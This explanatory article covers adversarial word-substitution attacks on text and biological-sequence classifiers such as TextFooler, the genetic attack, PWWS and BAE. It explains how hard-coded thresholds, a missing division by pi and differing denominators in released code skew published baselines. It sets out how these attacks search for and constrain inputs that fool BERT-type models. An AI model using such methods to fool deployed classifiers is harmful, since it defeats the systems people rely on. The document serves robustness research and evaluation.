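# How released adversarial attack code affects reported baselines in language and biological sequence research

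## How an attack on a text or biological sequence is built and scored

An adversarial attack searches for a small change to an input that makes a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. The input can be a film review that a classifier labels positive or negative. It can also be a protein, written as a string of letters for its amino acids, or a stretch of DNA, written in the letters A, C, G and T for its nucleotides. The model under attack is called the victim model. Researchers use attacks to measure how easily a model can be made to fail, and some train more robust models on the altered inputs.

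Anyone who proposes a new attack must compare it with older ones, called baselines. A baseline's score comes from running either the code its authors released or a version someone else wrote. Rules and fixed values in that code can make the older attack look weaker than it is, and sometimes stronger. This is hard to spot in a results table, which shows one percentage per attack and little about what the code allowed or how it calculated that percentage.

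### Why "small" is hard to define for a sequence

An attacker can change every pixel in a photograph too slightly for anyone to notice. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, point out that text has no equivalent, because two different sequences of words are never indistinguishable. Their example is Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" Replacing "summer's" with "winter's" changes the meaning, while replacing "compare" with "compares" keeps the meaning but breaks the grammar. If digits and symbols are scattered through the words, a reader can still work out the line, but it is many keystrokes away from the original. "Am I gonna compare thee" keeps the meaning and the grammar but still looks tampered with.

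Morris and colleagues derive from these cases four kinds of rule an attack may have to follow: preserve the meaning, preserve the grammar, stay close to the original spelling, and avoid suspicion. Which rules matter depends on the attacker's purpose. Someone circulating a pirated PDF only needs to preserve the meaning, because readers know the file has been altered and don't mind.

The problem is worse with proteins, because no reader can tell by looking whether an altered string of amino acids still "means" the same thing. *Query-Efficient and Scalable Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Discrete Sequential Data* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2022) uses experimental exchangeability, a laboratory measure of the mean effect on a protein's activity of exchanging one amino acid for another, and sets a threshold on it to list "synonyms" for each amino acid. In one example, the attack exchanges a handful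 of residues (single amino acids in the chain) and the victim model changes its label from non-enzyme to enzyme. Counting this as a success assumes that the altered protein is still not an enzyme. An average over many exchanges makes that assumption plausible but can't confirm it for a particular protein.

*GenoArmory* (2025), a framework for testing attacks on genomic models, describes adversarial examples for DNA as sequences that the model misclassifies but that are indistinguishable from the originals. Whether two sequences written in DNA's four letters count as indistinguishable depends entirely on the rule chosen for the attack.

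### The four parts of an attack

*TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) presents a software library that builds attacks from four parts: a goal, a set of allowed changes, a set of constraints and a search method. The survey *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes attacks the same way. The review "Perfect performance by the actor" illustrates how the parts fit together. A classifier built on BERT, a language model from Google, labels it positive with 99% confidence.

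The goal is a test on the model's output. Here it is untargeted, so any label other than positive passes. A targeted goal would require a specific wrong label chosen by the attacker.

A transformation, the library's term for the allowed changes, generates candidates. An attack might replace a word with one of its nearest neighbours in an embedding space, where words with similar uses lie close together. The neighbours of "perfect" might include "spotless", "flawless" and "perfectly".

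Constraints then remove some candidates. A part-of-speech rule removes "perfectly" because it is an adverb. A rule against changing very common words keeps "by" and "the" unchanged. Another rule may convert the old and new sentences into lists of numbers and require a minimum similarity between them. The remaining candidates form the search space.

The search method decides which of the remaining sentences to try. A common method, greedy search with word importance ranking, deletes each word in turn and records how far the model's confidence in the correct label falls. It starts with the word whose deletion lowers the confidence most, replaces it with the substitute that lowers the confidence furthest, and moves to the next word if the label hasn't changed. In this case, TextFooler, a word-substitution attack from 2019, needed only one swap to produce "Spotless performance by the actor",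 which the classifier labels negative with 100% confidence.

Attacks need search methods because the number of possible altered texts grows so fast. Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) calculate in *Searching for a Search Method* that a text of W words with T substitutes for each has (T + 1)^W − 1 altered versions. If three words of the review are open to change and each has four substitutes, there are 5³ − 1 = 124 altered sentences. With 100 such words, the number of versions has 70 digits. A greedy method tries only a small fraction of the versions, because it fixes one word before it looks at the next. By the formula that Lee and colleagues give for greedy attacks, it covers 12 of the 124 altered sentences in the three-word case.

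### The scores and what they divide by

Three numbers describe most attacks on classifiers. Lee and colleagues define them as follows.

| Score | Formula | Inputs that it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | inputs broken ÷ inputs attacked | those that the victim model first classified correctly |
| Modification rate | words or residues changed ÷ length of the sequence, then averaged | broken inputs only |
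| Query count | calls to the victim model ÷ inputs attacked | all attacked inputs, failures included |

Changing "perfect" to "spotless" alters one word in five, a modification rate of 20%. Instead of the success rate, some papers report after-attack accuracy, which is the model's accuracy once every successful change is in place. If the attack runs on all the correctly classified inputs, after-attack accuracy equals the original accuracy times one minus the success rate. For example, a model with 90% accuracy drops to 18% under an attack with an 80% success rate.

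The last column of the table causes more confusion than the formulas do. The evaluation code of OpenAttack, another attack library, divides successes by every input the user passes in and has no step that drops inputs the model already misclassified. Lee and colleagues ran two attacks on BERT with 500 news texts. PWWS, a greedy attack that takes synonyms from the dictionary database WordNet, fooled the model on 267 texts, and their own attack fooled it on 363. They report success rates of 57.1% and 77.4%. Dividing by all 500 texts gives 53.4% and 72.6%. A reader who found 57.1% in one paper and 53.4% in another could mistake the change in denominator for a difference in attack strength.

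Modification rates can also mislead, because each attack's average covers only the texts it succeeded on. In the same test, PWWS changed 18.3% of the words and the newer attack 17.8%, but on the 262 texts where both succeeded, the figures were 17.8% and 14.0%. The newer attack also succeeded on about a hundred texts where PWWS failed, and these presumably took more changes, which raised its average.

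Query counts vary in the same way. The documentation page *Robustness metrics*, for a package that attacks image models, defines the average query count over successful attacks only. A failed search often runs until it has nothing left to try, so excluding failures can make a weak attack appear to need few queries.

TextAttack contains two rules for deciding whether a targeted attack succeeded. The strict rule requires the model to predict the target label, while the lenient rule also counts the attack as a success if the target label was already the input's true label.

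### How a baseline gets into a paper

The easiest way to report a baseline is to quote the number from the original paper. That number depends on the original paper's victim model, test texts, constraints and denominator, all of which may differ in the new paper. Morris and colleagues write in the TextAttack paper that attacks are hard to compare partly because researchers often evaluate them on different data samples and victim models.

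Running the released code on the new paper's data and victim model removes that fault. It also preserves details that the original authors coded but left out of the text. But they wrote the program for their own experiments, and it may contain hard-coded settings that no option exposes, such as a similarity threshold or a cap on the number of substitutes. A user can run the program correctly without learning that these settings exist. A threshold that suited long film reviews may rule out nearly every change to a short headline, and the reported result will look like a weakness of the attack.

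The remaining option is to re-implement the published attack as a new program. This puts the old attack in the same framework as the new one, where researchers can inspect its parts. Morris and colleagues call this work time-consuming and error-prone because source code is often missing and papers omit small details that affect the results. Some differences from the original are deliberate. When Yoo and colleagues rewrote two attacks that breed new candidates from old ones, they found that the original programs didn't check text altered during the breeding step against the constraints, so they added the check. This was the right decision for comparing search methods, but it means the rewritten attacks search a smaller space than the published ones.

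The reproduction gap is the difference between a re-implementation's success rate and the published rate. A gap of zero does not prove that the re-implementation is correct, because an easier victim model can raise the success rate enough to hide a coding mistake that lowers it.

### A ranking that reverses

In a hypothetical example, two attacks are run on the same 100 texts, all of which the victim model classified correctly before the attacks. Attack A works under a loose similarity rule and makes the model misclassify 80 texts, while attack B works under a strict rule and makes it misclassify 50. A paper reports the two rates side by side and concludes that A is the better attack by 30 percentage points.

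Now run A under B's strict rule. It breaks 45.

| Invented example | Loose rule | Strict rule |
|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 80 of 100 | 45 of 100 |
| Attack B | not run | 50 of 100 |

Under the strict rule, B leads by five texts in 100, although neither search method changed. A's 30-point advantage came from sentences that only A could use. Chance could produce a five-text lead, so B has at most a modest edge. B's result under the loose rule is unknown. If B is the baseline and its strict threshold is set in the released code, the published comparison understates B's performance. If A is the baseline, the loose rule overstates A's performance.

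Yoo and colleagues ran one greedy search against one BERT model on the same 1,000 Yelp reviews, varying only the search space, which is defined by the source of substitutes and the constraints. The success rate was 39.5% in one space, 63.2% in another and 93.2% in the loosest. Within any one space, the best and worst of ten search methods differed by 17 to 24 percentage points. On this model and dataset, a paper that changed both the space and the search could easily have credited its search with a gain that came from the space.

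### Running, reproducing and comparing fairly

Whether the code runs, whether it reproduces the published number, and whether a comparison based on it is fair are separate questions. In the invented example, B's program may run without fault and return exactly the published 50%, but the comparison with A is still unfair. Conversely, a re-implementation that misses the published number because it uses a different victim model can still be a good baseline, as long as the new attack is tested on that same model.

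Yoo and colleagues describe a 2019 paper by Zhang and colleagues that claimed to outperform an earlier genetic attack but did not use a constraint to preserve meaning, which the earlier attack had. Yoo and colleagues left the 2019 attack out of their own benchmark because they could not replicate its results.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) offers the most careful test of whether a comparison between attack success rates is fair. The paper is about jailbreaks, prompts that get a language model to comply with harmful requests, but its argument also applies to classifiers. It treats a success rate as an estimate of the probability that an attack succeeds on a given population of inputs, under given conditions and a given definition of success. Comparing two rates makes sense if two requirements hold. The first is conceptual coherence, which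 means that the two underlying probabilities are worth comparing. The paper gives the analogy of a drug trial that compares two-year survival on a new treatment with three-year survival on the old one. Adding more patients would not fix that comparison, just as adding more texts would not fix the loose-against-strict comparison. The second requirement is measurement validity, which means that the score measures what it is claimed to measure. For example, the validity of the protein attack's success rate depends on the assumption that exchanging amino acids leaves the true label unchanged.

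To be compared coherently, attacks should share a victim model, data, constraints, query budget and scoring rule. Using an attack library doesn't guarantee this. TextAttack's documentation advises against comparing its ready-made attacks with their default settings, because each uses the constraints or thresholds of the paper it follows.

Which attack counts as stronger depends on the query budget, the number of calls that an attack may make to the victim model. On the Yelp and film reviews in the benchmark by Yoo and colleagues, greedy methods with word importance ranking did well within a few queries, but slower methods overtook them as the budget grew. Particle swarm optimisation, which moves a whole population of candidate texts through the search space, beat the widest beam search by 1.2% on average but needed about six times as many queries.

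## The first word-substitution attacks and the settings fixed in their code, 2018–2019

The genetic attack (2018), PWWS (2019) and TextFooler (2019) all replace words with near-synonyms until a classifier's prediction changes. They differ in where they get the substitutes, which ones they rule out and how they search. TextFooler's released code also differs from its paper, and those differences carry over to any baseline run with that code.

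### The genetic attack

Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, used a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of altered texts and breeds new ones from the most promising. The attacker needs only the victim model's predictions and confidence scores. The basic step is a routine called Perturb, which changes one word:

1. Perturb picks a word at random. Words with many close neighbours in an embedding space have a higher chance, and articles and prepositions have none.
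2. It lists the word's eight nearest neighbours and drops any that lie further away than 0.5. The embedding is "counter-fitted", which means that its makers adjusted it to pull synonyms together and push antonyms apart.
3. A language model ranks the remaining neighbours by how well they fit the surrounding words, and the top four stay.
4. The victim model scores the text with each of the four, and Perturb keeps the one that gives the target label the highest probability.

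The attack creates its first generation by calling Perturb 60 times on the original text. It succeeds if the victim model assigns the target label to the best of these texts. Otherwise, that text passes unchanged into the next generation, along with 59 children. Each child has two parents, chosen at random with better odds for texts that score higher on the target label. The child takes each word at random from one parent or the other, and then Perturb changes one more word. The search stops after 20 generations if it has not succeeded.

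Alzantot and colleagues also capped the share of words the attack could change at 20% for film reviews and 25% for textual entailment. In an entailment task, the model reads two sentences and decides whether the second (the hypothesis) follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The attack could change only the hypothesis. Hypotheses in SNLI, a large collection of such pairs, average nine words, and at that length the 25% cap allows two changes.

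On 1,000 correctly classified IMDB film reviews, the attack succeeded 97% of the time and changed 14.7% of the words. On 500 SNLI pairs, it succeeded 70% of the time and changed 23% of the words. The only baseline was Perturb applied greedily, without a population. It succeeded on 52% of the reviews, but Alzantot and colleagues left it out of the SNLI test because it never succeeded under the cap. They treated two other attacks from the same period as parallel work and did not run them.

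Perturb and the full attack use the same substitutes and constraints, so the 45-point gap on the reviews comes from the search. However, the full attack calls the victim model many more times. With a population of 60 texts, 20 generations and four candidates per change, it can make about 6,000 calls for one review.

### PWWS

Ren, Deng and colleagues published PWWS (probability weighted word saliency), a greedy attack based on WordNet, in 2019. In the TextAttack paper, Morris and colleagues list only one constraint for it, the ban on changing stop words (very common words) that they apply to every attack. They list none on similarity, grammar or the number of changed words.

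PWWS orders its word changes by two scores, according to the summary in TextAttack's README, as copied on Ecosyste.ms. Saliency is how strongly the model's prediction depends on a word, and the swap score is how far a synonym moves the prediction. A word the model relies on heavily drops down the order if none of its synonyms has much effect. The attack therefore has to try synonyms throughout the text before it can rank any words, which requires extra queries.

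### TextFooler

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, presented TextFooler as a simple, strong baseline for others to use. It uses the greedy search with word importance ranking, and the paper gives the ranking a formula. For a text X with correct label Y, the importance of word w is

I(w) = F_Y(X) − F_Y(X without w),

where F_Y is the model's confidence in Y. If the deletion alone changes the predicted label, the formula also adds the rise in confidence in the new label. For example, if deleting a word lowers a two-class model's confidence in "positive" from 0.90 to 0.60, the word scores 0.30. If the confidence drops to 0.30, the label flips and the word scores 0.60 + 0.60 = 1.20.

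After removing stop words from the ranking, TextFooler takes the most important word and looks up its 50 nearest neighbours in a counter-fitted embedding, keeping those with a cosine similarity above 0.7 (1 means two vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles). It then discards candidates with a different part of speech. It substitutes each remaining candidate into the sentence and measures how similar the new sentence is to the old one using the Universal Sentence Encoder, a model that turns a sentence into a vector. It discards candidates whose similarity falls below a threshold ε.

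If any of the remaining candidates changes the predicted label, TextFooler picks the one that keeps the sentence most similar to the original and stops. Otherwise it uses the candidate that most lowers the model's confidence in the correct label, then moves to the next word. If no candidate lowers that confidence, it leaves the word unchanged.

| | Genetic attack | PWWS | TextFooler, as published |
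|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutes | 8 nearest words in a counter-fitted embedding | WordNet synonyms | 50 nearest words in a counter-fitted embedding |
| Word similarity | distance of 0.5 or less | none listed | cosine above 0.7 |
| Grammar or context | best 4 by language model | none listed | same part of speech |
| Sentence similarity | none | none listed | encoder score above ε (no value given) |
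| Cap on changed words | 20% for reviews, 25% for entailment | none listed | none |
| Search | population of 60, up to 20 generations | greedy, by saliency and swap effect | greedy, by effect of deletion |

The word-similarity limits of the genetic attack and TextFooler are on different scales. Morris and colleagues express the genetic attack's limit as a cosine similarity of 0.75, which is equivalent to a squared distance of 0.5 between vectors of length one. Alzantot and colleagues describe it as a limit of 0.5 on the distance itself, which would be a cosine similarity of 0.875. On either reading, the genetic attack limits single-word substitutions more tightly than TextFooler, and it chooses from eight neighbours rather than 50.

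### TextFooler against published numbers

Jin and colleagues compared TextFooler with three earlier attacks, including the genetic attack but not PWWS. For the genetic attack, they list a 97.0% success rate with 14.7% of words changed on IMDB, and 70.0% with 23.0% changed on SNLI. These figures match those in the attack's 2018 paper, so Jin and colleagues evidently quoted them instead of running the attack again. TextFooler had a 99.7% success rate with 5.1% of words changed on IMDB, and 95.8% with 18.0% changed on SNLI.

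Jin and colleagues describe this as a comparison on the same target model and dataset, but the models used for SNLI were different. Alzantot and colleagues attacked their own network, which adds up word embeddings, whereas TextFooler attacked InferSent, a published sentence encoder. The genetic attack also had to turn "entailment" into "contradiction" or the reverse, while TextFooler could succeed with any wrong label, including "neutral". The genetic attack could change only about two words per hypothesis, and TextFooler had no limit.

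On IMDB, Alzantot and colleagues limited reviews to 100 words, while the reviews TextFooler attacked averaged 215, so the two modification rates aren't directly comparable. Alzantot and colleagues' rate of 14.7% is about 15 words in a 100-word review, and TextFooler's rate of 5.1% is about 11 words in a 215-word review. TextFooler still changed fewer words, but the relative difference is much smaller in word counts than in percentages.

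Both attacks' success rates were calculated over correctly classified inputs. Alzantot and colleagues sampled only such inputs. Jin and colleagues must have used the same denominator, because TextFooler cut InferSent's accuracy on SNLI from 84.3% to 3.5%, and 1 − 3.5/84.3 gives their reported success rate of 95.8%. However, the two evaluations differed in their models, goals and constraints, and a 2020 test by Morris and colleagues attributed TextFooler's higher success rate to its looser constraints.

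### The missing division by pi

The comparison above used quoted figures rather than running the genetic attack's code. Later researchers who wanted TextFooler as a baseline could run the code that Jin and colleagues released. TextAttack's developers examined that code when they rewrote the attack for their library, and noted in comments where it differs from the paper.

One of these comments concerns the sentence-similarity score. The angle θ between two sentence vectors runs from 0, when they point the same way, to π radians (180°), when they point in opposite directions. Angular similarity rescales this angle to run from 1 down to 0:

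similarity = 1 − θ/π.

TextAttack's developers write that the TextFooler code leaves out the division by π, so it computes

similarity = 1 − θ.

With a threshold t, the correct formula accepts angles up to π(1 − t) radians. Without dividing by π, the formula accepts angles only up to 1 − t radians, less than a third of the correct limit. At the code's threshold of 0.5, the limit is 0.5 radians, or 28.6° (cosine 0.878), instead of 90° (cosine 0).

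| Threshold | With the division: widest angle | Lowest cosine | Without the division: widest angle | Lowest cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 90° | 0 | 28.6° | 0.878 |
| 0.7 | 54° | 0.588 | 17.2° | 0.955 |
| 0.8 | 36° | 0.809 | 11.5° | 0.980 |

The code is also stricter than the paper describes. Jin and colleagues define the score as the cosine itself, so a threshold of 0.5 would mean an angle of 60°.

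The mistake may not have made the attack worse. With the correct angular formula, a threshold of 0.5 would reject almost nothing, because two passages that differ in a single word are very unlikely to have embeddings at right angles. If Jin and colleagues chose 0.5 by looking at the sentences it let through, they may have got roughly the strictness they wanted. The mistake causes problems when someone uses the same number in a correct formula, or assumes it is as strict as a 0.5 threshold in another paper. TextAttack reproduces the code's behavior by using the correct formula with a threshold of 1 − 0.5/π, or about 0.841.

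The threshold for single words, by contrast, is looser in the code than in the paper. The paper gives a minimum cosine similarity of 0.7, but TextAttack's developers found from the released code and some test results that the real value is 0.5. This widens the permitted angle between two word vectors from about 46° to 60°. TextAttack's version also lets nouns and verbs replace each other, whereas the paper requires the same part of speech.

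### The 15-word window and the short-text exemption

In TextAttack's version, which follows the released code, the sentence check encodes only a 15-word window of the text. It compares this window with the text as it stood just before the latest swap, rather than with the original.

Comparing only a 15-word window, rather than the whole text, makes the check stricter on long texts. One changed word is less than 0.5% of a 215-word review but nearly 7% of the window. Comparing the altered text with the latest version, rather than the original, makes the check looser, because small changes can add up. Each swap may turn the vector by up to half a radian, so three swaps within the same 15 words could in principle turn it by 1.5 radians. The cosine with the original passage would then be 0.07, even though each swap had passed the check. The paper's formal definition and prose compare the altered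 text with the original, but its algorithm listing compares it with the current version.

When the text is shorter than the window, TextAttack's recipe skips the check. Garg and Ramakrishnan built a later attack, BAE, on TextFooler's code. In an email quoted in TextAttack's recipe for BAE, one of them explains that they kept most of TextFooler's specifications for a fair comparison. These included the 15-word window and a lower threshold of 0.1 for shorter inputs, which the email's writer describes as "almost always accepting the new text".

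That description fits the correct formula, under which a threshold of 0.1 allows angles up to 162°. Without the division by π, the same threshold allows angles only up to 51.6° (0.9 radians), which requires a cosine of at least 0.622. If the code also applies this faulty formula to short texts, a weak check remains, and a substitute that completely changes a short sentence could fail it. That check is far looser than the check on longer texts, which requires a cosine of at least 0.878.

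### Text length decides which fault dominates

A 200-word film review falls under the strict rule, and leaving out π makes TextFooler's search space smaller than a reader of the paper would expect. A nine-word hypothesis is exempt from that rule, so its search space is larger than the paper implies. The looser threshold for single words applies to both. In datasets with texts of around 15 words, the same attack may apply the strict rule to one sentence and exempt the next.

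Jin and colleagues attacked BERT with and without the sentence check, which gives some idea of how much the check matters. The success rates below are calculated from the after-attack accuracy they report.

| Dataset | Average words | Success with the check | Success without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 8 | 95.5% | 96.0% |
| MultiNLI (entailment) | 11 | 88.7% | 90.7% |
| MR (short film reviews) | 20 | 86.6% | 92.8% |
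| IMDB | 215 | 85.0% | 87.7% |

Removing the check made almost no difference on SNLI, as one would expect if it was already nearly disabled for most hypotheses. This isn't proof, since an attack with 95.5% success has little room to improve. The similarity scores are also consistent with this explanation. Without the check, they dropped from 0.65 to 0.58 on MR but only from 0.45 to 0.44 on SNLI. Jin and colleagues attribute the small drop on entailment data to the encoder being less sensitive to changes in short sentences. Both explanations could be true, but the exemption alone would produce the same pattern, because an attack that skips the check on short sentences finds nearly the same substitutes with or without it.

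For longer texts, the experiment gives a rough upper limit on how much the missing π lowered TextFooler's success rate. A corrected formula at the same threshold would be stricter than no check and looser than the faulty one, so the attack's success rate should fall between the two columns. The correction would raise it by at most about three points on IMDB and six on MR, assuming the published runs used the same rule as the released code. These are estimates, because a greedy search doesn't guarantee that more candidates lead to more successes.

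The effect on the other scores is larger. Without the check, TextFooler changed 4.0% of the words in IMDB reviews instead of 6.1%, and made 884 queries per review instead of 1,134. When the check blocks the best substitute, a long review has many other words to attack, so the attack usually still succeeds, but with more changed words and more queries. If a later attack has a lower modification rate than TextFooler on long reviews, part of its lead could come from a division missing from TextFooler's code.

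### How later authors inherit the settings

The paper gives no value for ε, so anyone who wants to run TextFooler as published has to take the threshold from the code. According to a copy of the project's README on Ecosyste.ms, the user installs the packages, optionally computes the word similarities in advance, and then runs one script for classification or another for entailment. A user who keeps the defaults gets both the missing division and the short-text exemption.

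Changing the threshold doesn't easily fix either of them. To allow an angle of 60°, which the paper's description allows at a threshold of 0.5, the user would have to enter 1 − π/3, or about −0.05. Users are unlikely to try a negative similarity threshold unless they already know about the missing division. According to the BAE email, a value of 0.1 replaces the normal threshold on short texts, so raising the normal threshold would have no effect on them.

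BAE finds substitutes by hiding a word and using BERT to fill the gap. Garg and Ramakrishnan reported a cosine threshold of 0.8 for the sentence check, but TextAttack's developers note that BAE's code derives from TextFooler's and also lacks the division by π. Without that division, a threshold of 0.8 requires a cosine of at least 0.980. This matters less when comparing BAE with TextFooler, because both attacks use the same kind of rule. But anyone who builds a new attack with the stated cosine of 0.8 and runs BAE's code as a baseline allows the new attack an angle of up to 36.9° between sentence embeddings, and BAE only 11.5°.

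TextAttack's correction for BAE introduces a new discrepancy. The developers convert the threshold to 1 − 0.2/π, or about 0.936, which is right for angular similarity, but the recipe applies it to the cosine. A cosine of 0.936 allows an angle of 20.6°, so the rewritten BAE is looser than the program it is meant to copy. The TextFooler recipe doesn't have this problem, because it applies its converted threshold to the angular score.

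Users have raised some of these differences on GitHub. One asked whether the authors had since fixed the similarity-threshold issue reported in TextAttack, and whether the query counter really counted calls to the classifier. Another pointed out that the code measures a word's importance by replacing it with a marker for an unknown word, although the paper describes deleting it. Someone who had tried both replied that the difference was "not obvious". It probably matters little, but readers could not have learned of it from the paper.

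Suppose a later paper compares TextFooler with a new attack on long reviews and on headlines of about ten words. The new attack requires every altered text to have a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 with the original, which allows an angle of up to 60° for the whole text. On the reviews, TextFooler's code allows only 28.6° per swap, so the baseline may come out too weak. On the headlines, TextFooler's code applies almost no similarity limit while the new attack's limit stays the same, so the baseline may come out too strong. The results table would label both baselines "TextFooler", and a reader could easily conclude that the new method is better suited to long texts.

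## TextFooler and the genetic attack under the same constraints, 2020

TextFooler's published success rates were higher than the genetic attack's, but the two attacks differed in both search method and constraints. In 2020, Morris and colleagues separated the effects of these differences by asking people whether the altered texts met the constraints claimed for each attack, using the answers to set stricter limits, and running both search methods under the same constraints.

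### Four constraints and three tests

Morris and colleagues propose four kinds of constraint: semantics (meaning), grammaticality, overlap (closeness to the original spelling) and non-suspicion. Keeping the meaning usually keeps the correct label, but not always. If a classifier sorts passages into Modern and Early Modern English, changing "why" to "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label. Grammar matters to someone trying to get a plagiarised paper past a checker. Whether a sentence looks suspicious depends on the setting, since one that passes in a young child's homework may look odd in an academic paper.

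The papers introducing the two attacks both claimed that their adversarial examples preserve meaning and grammar and avoid suspicion. Morris and colleagues tested those three claims but left out overlap between the original and altered texts, which a program can calculate. They ran TextFooler against BERT on IMDB, Yelp and MR reviews, and the genetic attack against an LSTM (an older type of neural network) on IMDB, using 1,000 texts from each dataset. For the surveys, they drew 100 successful examples for each combination of attack and dataset and collected ten answers per example from paid online workers.

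In the survey on meaning, workers saw the original and altered texts side by side with the differences highlighted. They rated the statement "The changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Morris and colleagues set the pass mark at an average of 4 ("Agree"). TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack's 2.70.

The genetic attack did worse even though it limits single-word swaps more tightly. Morris and colleagues suggest that TextFooler's sentence-similarity check explains the difference. The victim models also differed, so the two averages don't isolate the effect of that check.

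To check grammar, they ran every successful example through LanguageTool, an open-source grammar checker. It found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's examples and 32% of the genetic attack's. Many were mistakes that people hardly ever make. The wrong verb form after an auxiliary, as in "can't compares", appeared 328 times in the altered texts and 25 times in the originals.

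The suspicion test covered only TextFooler on MR because judging long reviews takes too much time. Workers saw original and altered reviews in shuffled order and guessed which were real.

| | Judged real | Judged computer-altered |
|---|---|---|
| Original reviews | 814 | 186 |
| TextFooler's versions | 430 | 570 |

The workers were right 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. People found 57% of the altered texts suspicious, but some later papers mistakenly report the 69.2% as that share.

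### From ratings to thresholds

Morris and colleagues then looked for similarity limits that would match people's judgements, starting with single words. Workers rated whether replacing one word with another generally preserves a sentence's meaning. The researchers averaged the ratings within narrow bands of cosine similarity and chose a minimum of 0.9. This allows an angle of up to about 26° between two word vectors, compared with 60° in TextFooler's code and about 41° in their reading of the genetic attack.

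The researchers fixed the minimum word similarity at 0.9 and generated altered texts at five sentence-similarity thresholds from 0.95 to 0.99. They collected ten ratings for each of 100 examples per threshold. At 0.98, workers agreed on average that the meaning was preserved, so the researchers chose 0.98 as the minimum sentence similarity.

It is unclear which encoder the 0.98 refers to. The paper's appendix names a BERT model tuned to judge sentence similarity, while the README for the code Morris and colleagues released names the Universal Sentence Encoder, which TextFooler uses. Different encoders can give the same pair of sentences different scores, so anyone who uses 0.98 with the wrong encoder may get a stricter or looser rule than the one the raters approved.

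TFAdjusted is TextFooler's search with these two limits and LanguageTool added. Average ratings for meaning rose to 4.06 on IMDB, 3.94 on Yelp and 4.18 on MR, so Yelp fell just short of the pass mark. Workers' accuracy at spotting altered MR reviews dropped from 69.2% to 58.8%. The rate of new grammatical errors was necessarily zero because the attack rejects anything LanguageTool flags. However, the checker has trouble with MR's lower-case text.

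### The fall in success rate

The last three columns of this table come from a test in which Morris and colleagues removed one TFAdjusted constraint at a time.

| Dataset | TextFooler | TFAdjusted | Fall in points | No word limit | No sentence limit | No grammar check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 85.0% | 13.9% | 71.1 | 87.1% | 45.0% | 15.0% |
| Yelp | 93.2% | 5.3% | 87.9 | 74.6% | 22.9% | 5.8% |
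| MR | 86.6% | 10.6% | 76.0 | 52.9% | 28.7% | 11.6% |
| SNLI | 94.5% | 7.2% | 87.3 | 69.8% | 31.2% | 9.0% |
| MultiNLI | 95.1% | 14.8% | 80.3 | 82.7% | 44.4% | 15.4% |

The word limit accounts for most of the fall in success rate, and the grammar check for very little. On IMDB, the attack without a word limit succeeded slightly more often than TextFooler, even with the 0.98 sentence limit. A seemingly strict sentence limit evidently has little effect on long reviews without a limit on individual words as well.

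The TextFooler figures for IMDB and MR match the success rates calculated from the accuracies Jin and colleagues published, so Morris and colleagues probably took them from the original experiments. When they ran TextFooler on MR in TextAttack, its success rate was 91.1%, 4.5 points higher than the original figure. With that rate, the fall on MR would be 80.5 points instead of 76.0. The difference is small compared with the fall, but larger than the gap between the two search methods.

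### Two search methods under the same rules

For the controlled comparison, Morris and colleagues attacked one BERT model with 1,000 MR reviews. They ran both TextFooler's greedy search and the genetic algorithm under each set of constraints.

| | TextFooler's constraints, greedy | TextFooler's constraints, genetic | TFAdjusted's constraints, greedy | TFAdjusted's constraints, genetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
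| Success rate | 91.1% | 95.0% | 10.6% | 12.0% |
| Words changed | 18.9% | 17.2% | 11.1% | 11.0% |
| Queries per text | 77.0 | 3,225.7 | 27.1 | 4,431.6 |

The genetic algorithm had a higher success rate than TextFooler's search under both sets of constraints, by 3.9 points under the loose set and 1.4 under the strict one. Changing the constraints changed the success rate by more than 80 points with either search method. Morris and colleagues conclude that TextFooler's reported improvement came from more lenient constraints and not from a better search.

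The first half of that conclusion is well supported, at least for this model and dataset, because the greedy search did worse under both sets of rules. The 1.4-point gap under the strict rules is about 14 reviews in 1,000 and could be chance, but the 3.9-point gap under the loose rules is harder to explain by chance.

In the published SNLI results, the two attacks also had different victim models and goals, and the genetic attack had a cap on changed words. Morris and colleagues didn't run either search under the genetic attack's original constraints, so we can't tell from their experiment how much of the published gap each difference caused. TextFooler's more lenient constraints are still the most likely main cause, because success depends so strongly on the constraints.

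TextFooler has a sentence check that the genetic attack lacks, but a later test suggests that this check barely offset TextFooler's looser word limit. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, ran TextFooler with and without the check on 1,000 AG News texts and 1,000 short Yelp reviews. Removing the check raised the success rate from 85.0% to 88.8% on the news texts and from 90.5% to 91.4% on the reviews.

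The comparison did not limit both searches to the same number of queries. The genetic algorithm needed about 42 times as many queries as the greedy search under the loose rules and 164 times as many under the strict ones, so it is the stronger search only when the attacker can make many queries. The published genetic attack can use 240 queries on its first generation alone (60 texts with four candidates each), so an attacker limited to 100 queries per text would do better with TextFooler.

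The genetic attack's published 70% success rate on SNLI is a poor guide to the strength of its search, because a new attack with looser constraints can beat that figure without searching any better. A fairer baseline gives the genetic algorithm the new attack's constraints and reports how many queries each method used. Morris and colleagues made part of this easy by releasing AlzantotAdjusted, the genetic attack with the stricter constraints, which runs in TextAttack with one command. In their survey, the original attack's altered texts had the lowest ratings for preserving meaning, which is a reason not to treat the attack as merely underrated.

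### Whether constraints belong to the attack

One could argue that TextFooler's constraints are part of the method. Jin and colleagues chose which words to allow and how to check the sentences, and anyone who runs their program gets both the search and these rules. On this view, running the attack under other constraints tests a method they never proposed.

Morris and colleagues concede that their constraints aren't necessarily the best for every purpose, and that some attackers need fewer or looser ones. They object to papers that change the search and the constraints together and report a single success rate, because readers can't tell what caused the improvement. They also held the two attacks only to standards that the attacks' creators had claimed to meet.

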